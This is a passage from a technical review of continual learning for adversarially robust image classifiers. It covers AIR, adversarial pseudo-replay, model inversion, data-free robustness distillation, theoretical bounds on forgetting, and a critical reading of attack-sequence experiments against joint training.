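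An invented example shows another problem with blended outputs. For the classes dog, cat and ship, suppose the old model outputs the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for an attacked dog image and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for an attacked ship image. With α = 0.6, the blended output is (0.34, 0.28, 0.38). But the old model's output for the blended image might be (0.15, 0.10, 0.75), because networks do not respond to a blend by averaging. The new model starts as a copy of the old one, so it has the same output. Using the blended output as the target would therefore produce a penalty of 0.31 before any training, and reducing that penalty would move the new model away from the old one. If the old model labels the blended image directly, the penalty starts at zero.

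AIR also includes a regulariser based on R-Drop, an existing technique that runs an input through a network twice with different dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and penalises disagreement between the outputs. Zhou and Hua use it to compare the attacked image with its noisy copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(KL\big(f_t^1(x')\,\Vert\,f_t^1(x_{\text{IR}})\big) + KL\big(f_t^2(x')\,\Vert\,f_t^2(x_{\text{IR}})\big)\Big)$$

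where the superscripts mark two passes through the new model with different dropout. The full loss adds everything to the ordinary adversarial training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_{\text{SD}}\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{IR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

Suppose a network that already resists PGD is learning to resist FGSM on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images. One batch goes through these steps, with invented probabilities for a single image of a dog:

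1. Compute an FGSM attack on each image against the current weights, and compare the new model's predictions with the true labels. If it gives the attacked dog (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for dog, cat and ship, the classification loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92.
2. Make a noisy copy of each attacked image and run it through both models. If the old model gives the noisy dog (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the new model gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the isotropic penalty is 0.02.
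3. Shuffle the batch, blend each attacked image with its new partner, and run the blends through both models. If the old model gives the blend of dog and ship (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the new model gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the anisotropic penalty is 0.03.
4. Run the attacked and noisy images through the new model twice with different dropout. Ignoring the small differences that dropout causes, the regulariser compares (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and comes to 0.02.
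5. Add the weighted losses, update the new model only, and discard the substitutes.

Together, the losses link the true label to the old model's output. The classification loss pushes the new model's output on the attacked dog towards the label, the regulariser keeps that output close to the new model's output on the noisy dog, and the isotropic penalty keeps the output on the noisy dog close to the old model's. If the old model misclassifies the noisy dog, the original conflict returns in a weaker form, spread over two images.

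AIR's substitutes show the same classes as the old adversarial examples and lie near the same photographs, but they contain none of the old attack's perturbations. Zhou and Hua reason that old and new adversarial examples both lie close to the clean image, so agreement around the new ones should carry over to the old. But random noise is a poor way to explore that neighbourhood. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, pixel changes whose signs all match those of the weights shift the response by εmn, while changes with random signs mostly cancel and shift it by only about εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so random noise is about 55 times weaker than an attack of the same size.

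AIR's protection probably depends a good deal on what the old and new attacks have in common. FGSM and PGD, for example, follow the same gradients under the same limit. AIR often came close to joint training, but Zhou and Hua's *Supplementary Material for “Defense without Forgetting”* (2024) shows that it fell 27 points short on a visible-patch attack after learning FGSM.

### New images pushed towards old classes

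When classes arrive in sequence, adding noise to new images or cropping them cannot produce images of old classes, such as a cat from a ship. Honda's adversarial pseudo-replay, presented at the WACV conference in 2026, attacks new images until the old model's features for them resemble those of an old class. The aim is clean accuracy, and all the results are for unattacked images.

Before discarding the images of a class, the method stores their average feature vector, μ. It then trains on new classes as follows.

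1. For each old class, run augmented new images through the old feature extractor and choose the 200 whose features lie nearest to the class average. For the old class "bus", these might be mostly streetcars. The method records which images it chose and how it cropped or otherwise augmented them, so it doesn't have to store copies.
2. During training, load a batch of these candidates and alter their pixels over a few steps to bring their features closer to the class average.
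3. Train the new model to match the old model's logits for the old classes, both on the altered candidates and on ordinary new images. The classification loss uses only the ordinary new images and the logits for the new classes.

Each step of the alteration is

$$x \leftarrow x - a\,\frac{\nabla_x L\big(\phi_{t-1}(x),\, \mu_c\big)}{\big\lVert \nabla_x L\big(\phi_{t-1}(x),\, \mu_c\big)\big\rVert_2^2}$$

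where ϕₜ₋₁ is the old feature extractor, L the distance between its output and the average μ for class c, and a the strength of the attack. Honda adds random noise to the target average so that the substitutes for a class are more varied. Unlike an ordinary attack, the procedure sets no limit on the change to the image, and the altered images are visibly noisy.

Training also changes the feature extractor, so the stored averages become out of date. After each task, Honda runs attacked images through the old and new extractors and shifts each average by the mean difference between the two sets of features. It updates the covariance matrices with a similar correction.

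Honda tested the parts of the method on a hundred ImageNet classes, learned ten at a time. The network assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features, accounting for how that class's features vary. With the corrected averages but no substitutes, it classified 60.47% of test images correctly at the end of the sequence. Adding the nearest new images as substitutes lowered this to 58.85% if they were unaltered and raised it to 62.88% if they were altered. Joint training reached 85.39%.

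The 58.85% result also suggests that substitutes like AIR's would not work well in a class sequence. Honda's unaltered candidates were already the closest matches among randomly augmented new images, and distilling on them made the results worse overall.

The stored class averages are a small memory. In Honda's experiment, the averages for 90 classes took up 0.18 MB, about as much as one uncompressed image of the size used. The covariance matrices needed another 94 MB, or about 3 MB after compression.

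Honda's substitutes resemble an old class as the old extractor summarises it. They miss much of the class's appearance and variety, and anything the extractor ignores. They also contain no information about how images of the old class respond to attack. The method might work differently with a robust old model, because adversarial training makes features harder to move with small pixel changes. Reaching an old class's average would probably take larger changes, which might make the substitutes more realistic or make the procedure fail.

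### Images synthesised from the old model

Model inversion doesn't need new images at all. It freezes the old model and adjusts an image, usually starting from random noise, until the model assigns it to a chosen class y. Since many meaningless images can satisfy that condition, most versions also use statistics that the network recorded during its original training. A common form, with the weights on the terms left out, is

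$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; CE\big(f_{t-1}(x),\, y\big) + \sum_l \Big(\lVert \mu_l(x) - \mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - \sigma_l^2\rVert_2\Big)$$

The cross-entropy (CE) term makes the model recognise class y in the synthetic images. The sum makes the mean and variance of the activations in each layer l match the values μₗ and σₗ² stored in the network's batch normalisation layers. Inversion computes these statistics over a batch of synthetic images and adjusts the whole batch together.

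*Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduced DeepInversion, a well-known form of pseudo-replay, and compared it with replay. Before adding new classes to a ResNet-18, the experimenters synthesised 250 images for each old class. For comparison, they trained with the same number of real old images, labelled either with the true classes or with the old model's outputs. Synthetic images gave results very close to those from real images, and occasionally better ones. This is encouraging evidence that substitutes can match replay of equal size, but it concerns ordinary accuracy, not adversarial robustness.

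Over a long sequence of tasks, inversion can harm even ordinary accuracy. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* that a class label contains very little information compared with the features behind it. An inverted image could score highly as a bird because of its feathery texture, yet have features unlike those of any real bird. Training on such images can make the network worse at recognizing real birds. The next round of inversion then starts from this damaged network, so the errors can build up.

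Tong and colleagues address this by storing a Gaussian distribution of the real features for each class, along with a small model that helps select realistic samples from it. They then use inversion to match a sampled feature vector instead of just a label. To save time, they first invert the network one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the pixels, finding an input to each layer that produces the output the next layer needs. A few steps of ordinary inversion then correct the remaining errors. The feature distributions are a small memory of the old data, much like Honda's averages.

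Another option is to train a separate network to produce the substitutes. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) traces this approach, generative replay, to Shin and colleagues, who trained a generator alongside the classifier. The classifier labels the generated samples, which are then mixed with real data from the current task for training. This requires keeping a second network, which may also forget how to produce the older classes. Generated and inverted images may also reveal information about the original data, which weakens the privacy argument for using them.

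Data-free robustness distillation applies these techniques to adversarial distillation when the robust teacher's training data are unavailable. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to produce images that the teacher assigns to the intended class, that match the stored layer statistics, and on which the teacher and student disagree. It then computes attacks on these images. The student learns to match the teacher's output for the unattacked image, both when given that image (weight 5/6) and when given the attacked version (weight 1/6).

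Their method, FERD, is also meant to protect all classes more evenly. It generates more images of classes on which the teacher has poor robustness, and it spreads the attacks across many wrong answers instead of the easiest few. The table shows some results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. DFHL is an earlier method for the same problem, and Li and colleagues adapted DeepInversion by adding PGD attacks to its synthetic images.

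| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack accuracy on the weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 71.22% | 42.22% | 25.19% | 11.60% |
| DFHL | 74.42% | 51.23% | 36.37% | 18.50% |
| FERD | 79.86% | 55.10% | 39.33% | 19.60% |

A student can therefore gain considerable robustness without seeing a real image. But AutoAttack accuracy is 15 to 17 points below PGD accuracy for all three methods. The gap is usually only a few points for networks adversarially trained on real images, so PGD accuracy overstates these students' robustness.

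The synthetic images resemble what the teacher recognises as each class, and attacks on them also transfer some of the teacher's behaviour under attack. But the images miss variation in the real data that the teacher's outputs and stored statistics don't record. For a class sequence, they have an advantage over AIR's copies because they represent the old classes.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether model inversion or data-free robustness distillation preserves robustness over a sequence of attacks or classes. The results for FERD come from a single transfer in which the student had nothing new to learn. In a sequence, each student would become the next teacher. Li and colleagues found that distillation considerably widened the teacher's differences in robustness between classes, so repeating it could leave the weakest classes with little protection.

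### Features drawn from stored statistics

A defender can also replay features instead of images. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study sequences of attacks where each stage provides only a few adversarial examples. Their method fits a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell-shaped distributions, to the features of earlier adversarial examples and later draws replacement features from it.

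These substitutes resemble the features that the extractor produced for the old attacked images. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026), features drawn from the mixtures had an average distance of 0.92 from real PGD features, compared with 1.55 for features drawn from a single Gaussian. For AutoAttack, the distances were 1.05 and 1.74. But features contain no pixels, so replaying them trains only the layers after the feature extractor. If the extractor changes, the stored distributions become out of date, as Honda's averages do.

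Unlike inversion, this approach has been tested for robustness over attack sequences. It outperformed all competing methods on every attack in a sequence of ten on ImageNet, though feature replay accounts for only part of the advantage. On a shorter sequence, Wang and colleagues gave some of the competing methods the same pre-training as their own. Their method beat the best of these, SSEAT, by 1.9 points under PGD and 1.7 under AutoAttack. Even this smaller lead can't be credited to the replayed features alone, because the method also uses a loss that balances the different attacks.

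Some of the robustness figures also need checking. In one set of tests with fifty-step PGD, the method's accuracy was 27.66% with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 55.78% with a limit of 16/255. A larger limit gives the attacker more freedom and should lower accuracy. Every method in those tests shows the same reversal, so the most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels for the two limits.

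## Theoretical results on regularisation and replay

Distillation and pseudo-replay train the new model to match the old one on inputs the defender has now, in the hope that the two will also agree on inputs the defender no longer has. How far this agreement extends depends on how quickly each model's output changes as the input changes.

Most theorems about continual learning don't include an attacker. Negative results still apply to robustness, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Positive results don't automatically apply, since a network can keep classifying clean images correctly after losing its resistance to attack.

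### How far agreement extends

Let z be an input on which the defender compared the two models, and x an old input at distance d from it. Suppose the models' outputs differ by at most e at z, and neither output changes by more than L per unit of distance between z and x. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\lVert f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)\rVert \le{}& \lVert f_t(x)-f_t(z)\rVert + \lVert f_t(z)-f_{t-1}(z)\rVert\\
&+ \lVert f_{t-1}(z)-f_{t-1}(x)\rVert \;\le\; e+2Ld
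\end{aligned}$$

This bound is a simple illustration, not a published theorem. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because two models that nearly agree at z can differ by the full e + 2Ld at x if the old model's output falls by L per unit of distance while the new model's rises by L.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give realistic values for L and d in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they searched for the highest ratio of the change in the network's outputs, summed over the ten classes, to the largest change in any pixel. They kept pixel changes within the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average ratio was 26.23 for an adversarially trained network and 425.71 for an ordinary one. They also found that the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. The table uses L = 26 and an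 invented e of 0.1.

| Old input x, compared with the attacked image z | Distance d | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the same image | 0.031 | 1.7 |
| Same image under another attack with the same limit | 0.063 | 3.4 |
| Closest possible image of another class | 0.212 | 11.1 |
| Any image | 1 | 52.1 |

If the outputs are logits, a bound of 3.4 means that the correct class's lead over any other class can shrink by at most 3.4. The old model's correct prediction is therefore preserved if its lead was more than 3.4, which means it gave the correct class over about thirty times the probability of the runner-up. Robust networks are often less confident than that on attacked images. For the closest image of another class, the ratio would have to be over 60,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

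Smoother networks have better guarantees. For another attack on the same image, the bound would be about 54 for the ordinary network but only 1.1 for the smoothest CIFAR-10 network Yang and colleagues trained, which combined TRADES with dropout. This is a reason to distill from a robust model and keep the new one smooth, as FLAIR's flatness penalty and ALR are meant to do.

The numbers are optimistic for two reasons. A guarantee requires the largest L anywhere between the two inputs, but 26 is an average. Yang and colleagues also measured L only within 0.031 of each image, so the last two rows assume that the network is equally smooth beyond that distance.

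The second row also applies only to attacks that limit the change to each pixel. StAdv, the spatial distortion attack, can change some pixel values by nearly the full range by shifting a sharp edge one pixel, and a visible patch can change values by as much. By this measure of distance, either attack can move an image as far from its clean version as an image of another class is.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

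Dai and colleagues prove a bound that involves only one network. Let h be the network's logits, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the altered versions of image x that two attacks allow. Let 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ be the expected losses under these attacks, numbered so that 𝓛₁ is the larger. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for n images drawn at random, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_1(h)-\mathcal{L}_2(h)\le{}& \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\\
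&\qquad+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D,
\qquad D=M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}
\end{aligned}$$

Each maximum is the furthest that one of the two attacks can move the logits of image xᵢ. M₁ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. D accounts for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.014 times M₂.

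The proof has four steps.

1. Take the most damaging version of one image under each attack. Their losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between their logits.
2. That distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits, by the triangle inequality.
3. Each of those distances is at most the furthest that the attack can move the logits.
4. Average over the n images, and use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value.

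(The last step seems to contain a small slip. The difference between two losses can run from −M₂ to M₂, which is twice the range the proof uses, so D should be twice as large.)

Corollary 3.2 places the same limit on a different gap, between the union loss and the clean loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{1,2}(h)-\mathcal{L}(h)\le{}& \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\\
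&\qquad+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D
\end{aligned}$$

Here 𝓛₁,₂ is the expected loss when the attacker uses whichever attack raises the loss more on each image, and 𝓛 is the loss on clean images.

For cross-entropy, M₁ is √2. If one attack can move the logits by 1.0 on average and the other by 1.5, the gap is at most √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5, plus D. This bound is loose, since a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. The theorem is more useful for showing what training should reduce than for certifying a particular network.

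The same argument works whichever attack is worse, so it also limits the new network's loss under an old attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old attack}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{new attack}} + M_1(\text{movement}_{\text{old}}+\text{movement}_{\text{new}})+D$$

where each movement is the corresponding average in the theorem. Training on the new attack lowers the first term, and adding ALR lowers the new attack's movement. Neither directly controls the old attack's movement unless the two attacks allow similar changes. FGSM and PGD with the same limit allow exactly the same changes, so reducing the worst movement for one reduces it for the other. StAdv and an ℓ2 attack overlap much less. A defender who can rerun the old attack can control both movements directly.

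The theorem covers adversarial loss, but it assumes the loss has an upper limit and a finite M₁, and neither of the usual measures meets both conditions. Dai and colleagues note that cross-entropy has no upper limit, whereas the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, has one. But the 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite M₁. Cross-entropy capped at some maximum would meet both conditions, though the result would then not bound robust accuracy directly.

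The sampled images must also be independent of the network, which rules out its training images. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, so logits that move little on training images may move more on new ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues was 49.94 percentage points more accurate under PGD on its training images than on test images.

A small gap between union and clean loss doesn't guarantee a low loss. Dai and colleagues followed an ℓ2-robust network through 25 epochs of fine-tuning on both the ℓ2 attack and StAdv. The gap was closely related to the logit movement, and regularisation reduced both, but the gap still grew in every run. With regularisation, both losses fell but the clean loss fell faster, while without it the clean loss fell and the union loss rose.

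Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not compare different models, such as the original robust network and the fine-tuned one. Their results therefore do not bound how much robustness a network loses when fine-tuned.

### What a learner has to remember

It seems that one network could handle all the classes, so forgetting isn't unavoidable in that sense. Yang and colleagues prove that if images from different classes are always more than twice the attack limit apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and fully robust. CIFAR-10's training and test images easily meet this condition. However, the classifier in their proof measures an image's distance from every class, which requires the old images or an equivalent description of them. A memory-free learner has to find a good classifier without either.

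Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, studied what a learner needs to avoid ever forgetting. Their analysis covers any pass-or-fail test of performance on a task, such as keeping the average error below a threshold. An optimal learner must pass the test on every task seen so far, whatever sequence of tasks arrives.

Suppose there are four possible networks, A, B, C and D. A, B and C pass the first task, and the learner chooses A. Only C and D pass the second task, so only C passes both. A learner that has kept only A cannot tell whether C or D passed the first task. To be sure of finding a network that passes both tasks, whatever the second task is, it has to keep a record that A, B and C all passed the first.

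Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal continual learner generally needs perfect memory if the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any network. Perfect memory means keeping a record of every network that solves all the tasks so far, except that one network can represent any group that no task could distinguish. The record doesn't have to include the old data. A frozen copy of the old model falls short because it is like remembering only one of those networks, and that one may not solve the next task.

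They also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it in general. The problem is NP-hard even for a linear model with a limit on its prediction error.

Neither theorem shows that replay beats distillation. NP-hardness applies to every method, and a small buffer of images isn't perfect memory either. Knoblauch and colleagues favour replay because stored samples approximate the earlier tasks, while a regulariser relies on assumptions about which networks suit both old and new tasks. This interpretation is reasonable, and they cite experiments that support it, but it isn't part of the proof.

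The framework can include adversarial training on a sequence of classes if its pass-or-fail test is a limit on robust loss, though its worked examples use ordinary prediction error. It fits a sequence of attacks less well, because the test changes while the images stay the same, and such closely related tasks may not be varied enough for the memory theorem to apply.

The memory a learner needs also depends on whether it can return to earlier tasks. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) analyses an algorithm that makes c passes over k tasks. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the training data it stores grow as k to the power 2/c. With four passes, for example, quadrupling the number of tasks only doubles the stored data. A defender facing a sequence of attacks can make extra passes by rerunning old attacks on the same images, but this is impossible when each task brings new classes and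 the old images are not stored.

### Telling old classes from new ones

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, identified a more specific problem with learning classes in sequence. They studied methods that protect important weights from change. Even if these methods preserve every distinction the network has already learned, nothing ensures that an old image will score higher for its own class than for a new one, because the old image is no longer available when the network gains an output for the new class.

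They illustrate this with a linear layer and four data points. The old points are (−1, 1) in class 0 and (1, 1) in class 1, and the layer classifies them with the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). It then learns (0, −2) as class 2 and (−3, −2) as class 3, with the old weights frozen. The new weights separate the new classes from each other, but the old point (−1, 1) now scores 4 for class 3 and only 1 for its own class.

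In their example, the new points also score higher for old classes than for their own, so a loss over all four classes would reject those weights. But changing the weights for class 2 to (0, −1) and for class 3 to (−5, 3) gives a case that such a loss would accept:

| Data point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), class 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | **8** |
| (1, 1), class 1 | −1 | **1** | −1 | −2 |
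| (0, −2), class 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** | −6 |
| (−3, −2), class 3 | 3 | −3 | 2 | **9** |

The layer now classifies both new points correctly but assigns the first old point to class 3. Changing the class 3 weights to (−1, −0.5) would make it classify all four points correctly, but the new data provide no basis for choosing those weights.

The proof by Lesort and colleagues covers only penalties on weight changes, but output distillation also fails on this modified example. The old-class logits have not changed on any input, so a distillation penalty on them is zero everywhere, including on the misclassified old point. To detect the mistake, the learner needs an input resembling that point and a loss that compares class 0 with class 3. Pseudo-replay can provide such an input, but if it distills only the old-class logits, the loss still doesn't compare the two classes.

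A task label at test time removes the problem, because the network then chooses only among the classes of one task. Lesort and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets of small images, each with ten classes. Without task labels, the weight-protection methods did little better than plain fine-tuning, but with labels they did much better. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked well with or without labels. These experiments did not include adversarial attacks, but the failure applies to robust accuracy too.

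### Recent theorems about replay

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, studied generative models that produce a mixture of old and new behaviour. Let β be the share of old behaviour. If old and new outputs never overlap, the loss on new data contains the term

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is zero. Training on new data alone therefore removes the old behaviour, even if the model had learned it perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data is old samples, the best value of β becomes λ.

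A classifier's cross-entropy on new images contains the same term, where β is the total probability the classifier gives to old classes. FLAIR's separate losses remove this pressure.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that a model can retain old behaviour without stored data. If it trains on its own outputs, towards a target that includes the old behaviour, the share of old behaviour can settle at the intended level. A generative model can produce examples of its old behaviour, but a classifier can't produce images, so a defender would need a generator or model inversion to do something similar. The theorems assume two well-defined kinds of behaviour, mostly with Gaussian distributions, and don't include an adversarial loss.

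Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) proved in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* that a network can forget a task even when it trains on all past data at every stage. They analysed a small network learning a series of two-class tasks, where each input contains a useful signal and noise. Earlier tasks help a later one in proportion to their similarity to it and the cube of their signal strength. If noise from later tasks outweighs the accumulated signal, accuracy on an old task can fall from near-perfect to about chance. With enough signal, replay can instead improve accuracy on a task that the network first learned poorly. Their analysis uses an ordinary logistic loss and no adversarial attacks.

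More replay may not always be better, either. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) derived bounds that favour combining a limited number of old examples with the current data over replaying everything. A memory-free method could therefore match a particular replay method and still forget a good deal.

### Predictions for the two settings

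Memory-free methods should work best when the old and new attacks allow similar changes to an image and the network is smooth. They should do worse when a spatial distortion or a visible patch follows a pixel-limited attack, or when the order is reversed. AIR's 27-point shortfall on a patch attack after learning FGSM fits this prediction. Rerunning the old attack should help most in these cases, because it controls logit movement that training on the new attack leaves uncontrolled.

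When classes arrive in sequence, distilling on new images is likely to preserve some distinctions among the old classes but often fail to separate old classes from new ones. Even a few stored images per class could therefore help more than a better penalty on new images, provided the loss compares all the classes. Synthetic images could do the same if they are close enough to the old ones. But they would preserve robustness only if attacks also affected them as they did the old images, which none of these theorems guarantees.

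## Attack-sequence experiments judged against joint training

Zhou and Hua tested AIR on sequences of up to five attacks and concluded that it can approximate or exceed joint training, which they treated as an upper bound. The results support this conclusion for some datasets and attack orders but not others. Joint training is also a poor upper bound for accuracy on a single attack.

### The set-up

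The main experiments use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For MNIST, Zhou and Hua trained a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For both CIFAR datasets, they trained 34-layer wide residual networks and ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255.

The sequences treat clean images, FGSM and PGD as separate tasks. Zhou and Hua ran all six ordered pairs of these tasks, as well as the three-task sequence of clean images, FGSM and then PGD, and its reverse. Four of the pairs include clean images and so involve only one attack. Their supplement adds Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), visible patches, an ℓ2-limited version of PGD, and a sequence of five tasks.

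The experiments compared AIR with four simpler methods. Plain adversarial training trains on each attack in turn. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and less-forgetting learning (LFL) penalises changes to the network's features. Feature extraction freezes everything except the last fully connected layers.

None of the four uses a replay buffer or reruns old attacks, so joint training was the only method compared with AIR that revisited them. The comparison also omits Learning without Forgetting, the simplest form of output distillation.

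### Where AIR matches joint training

The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, on the first and last tasks of some sequences. "Plain" means plain adversarial training.

| Dataset and sequence | First task, plain | First task, AIR | First task, joint | Last task, plain | Last task, AIR | Last task, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PGD, FGSM | 17.14 | 43.00 | 42.56 | 60.24 | 52.26 | 49.81 |
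| CIFAR-10: FGSM, clean | 34.90 | 42.32 | 57.65 | 83.83 | 82.85 | 86.10 |
| CIFAR-10: patch, FGSM | 17.19 | 30.46 | 57.76 | 58.31 | 54.48 | 43.83 |
| CIFAR-10: PGD, FGSM, patch, AutoAttack, clean | 24.62 | 36.82 | 36.45 | 75.20 | 72.90 | 74.27 |
| CIFAR-100: PGD, FGSM | 20.89 | 23.40 | 21.45 | 30.47 | 27.51 | 35.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: FGSM, PGD | 14.04 | 22.62 | 30.76 | 26.67 | 28.01 | 28.34 |

The first row is the best case for AIR, which kept the resistance to PGD that plain training lost and beat joint training on both attacks. Its 0.44-point lead under PGD is too small to mean much, because with 10,000 test images the sampling error on each score is about half a point. Zhou and Hua also report only one figure per score. They mention that AIR's performance can fluctuate during training and suggest monitoring it to pick a better model.

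AIR clearly failed in the second row. After it learned clean images, its accuracy under FGSM was 15 points below joint training's. The other three protective methods all did better, with feature extraction keeping 45.27%, EWC 43.85% and LFL 42.77%.

The size of that shortfall is uncertain because one of the joint-training scores is presumably a typing error. Joint training sees all the tasks at once, so its scores should not depend on their order, and in the other pairs of the main experiments they don't. But for clean images and FGSM on CIFAR-10, Zhou and Hua report its FGSM accuracy as 57.65% in one order and 47.65% in the reverse order. If 47.65% is correct, AIR fell short by 5 points instead of 15. If 57.65% is correct, AIR's 51.48% on FGSM in the reverse order is below joint training instead of above it.

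The next table counts how many of AIR's scores beat joint training's, using the figures as printed. It covers every sequence made up only of clean images, FGSM and PGD, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Dataset | Easier tasks first | Harder tasks first | Average difference from joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | +0.07 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | −0.05 points |
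| CIFAR-100 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | −2.51 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | −4.27 points |

AIR won 29 of the 58 comparisons. It was about level with joint training on the two ten-class datasets and behind it on the two with more classes.

AIR compares better with joint training on PGD accuracy alone, and these results are the strongest support for the claim that it approaches joint training. When FGSM and PGD have the same perturbation limit, an image that withstands PGD should nearly always withstand FGSM as well, so PGD accuracy is close to the union accuracy, which Zhou and Hua don't report. Across eighteen PGD scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AIR ranged from 3.65 points below joint training to 1.96 above. Most of its losses to joint training on CIFAR-100 were on clean images or under FGSM.

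However, some of the figures break the expected pattern of lower accuracy under PGD than under FGSM. In all three CIFAR-10 sequences that end with FGSM and then PGD, the plainly trained network was less accurate under FGSM, for example 40.70% against 44.04%. So was AIR on Tiny-ImageNet, with 22.62% under FGSM and 28.01% under PGD. Zhou and Hua may have used a larger perturbation limit for FGSM in those tests, or the networks may have masked gradients, which point gradient attacks in misleading directions so that extra steps don't help.

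If AIR's true accuracy under FGSM were at least 28.01%, it would be under 3 points behind joint training in that row instead of 8. The opposite attack order on Tiny-ImageNet doesn't have this problem, and there AIR reached 21.07% under PGD, 7 points below joint training's 28.34%.

AIR had mixed results on attacks with different kinds of limit. When ℓ2-limited PGD came before ℓ∞-limited PGD, AIR beat joint training on both attacks. In the reverse order, it was 4.7 points behind joint training on the ℓ∞ attack and level on the ℓ2 attack. AIR also trailed joint training by 4.6 to 7.8 points on the earlier task in all four sequences of image corruptions such as snow and Gaussian noise.

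### Why joint training is not an upper bound for each attack

*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) gives the usual justification for judging continual methods against joint training, which is that joint training uses strictly more information than any of them. A learner with all the attacks available could imitate any continual method, so its best possible result can't be worse. But a particular joint training recipe may fall far short of that result.

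*Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) calls joint training an upper bound in the sense that it gives the best compromise over all tasks within the network's capacity. A network can therefore beat joint training on one attack by doing worse on another.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some attacks force such a trade-off. In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label most of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label.

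Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum is then about 300 for class +1, give or take 100, so it identifies the class almost perfectly.

- An ℓ∞ attack may change every feature by 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature but moves the sum of the weak ones from 300 to −300.
- An ℓ1 attack may make changes that add up to 2. This is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum only from 300 to 298.

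A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the first attack but fails against the second, while one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error over the two attacks below one half, the error rate of random guessing.

The trade-off between attacks is less extreme on real images, but it still appears. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained only on an ℓ∞ attack classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, and one trained only on an ℓ1 attack classified 66.2% correctly under its own. These two specialists averaged 68.6%, while the better of two jointly trained networks averaged 64.1% over both attacks. Training for robustness to several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error. A continual method could therefore beat joint training on one attack just by staying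 more specialised.

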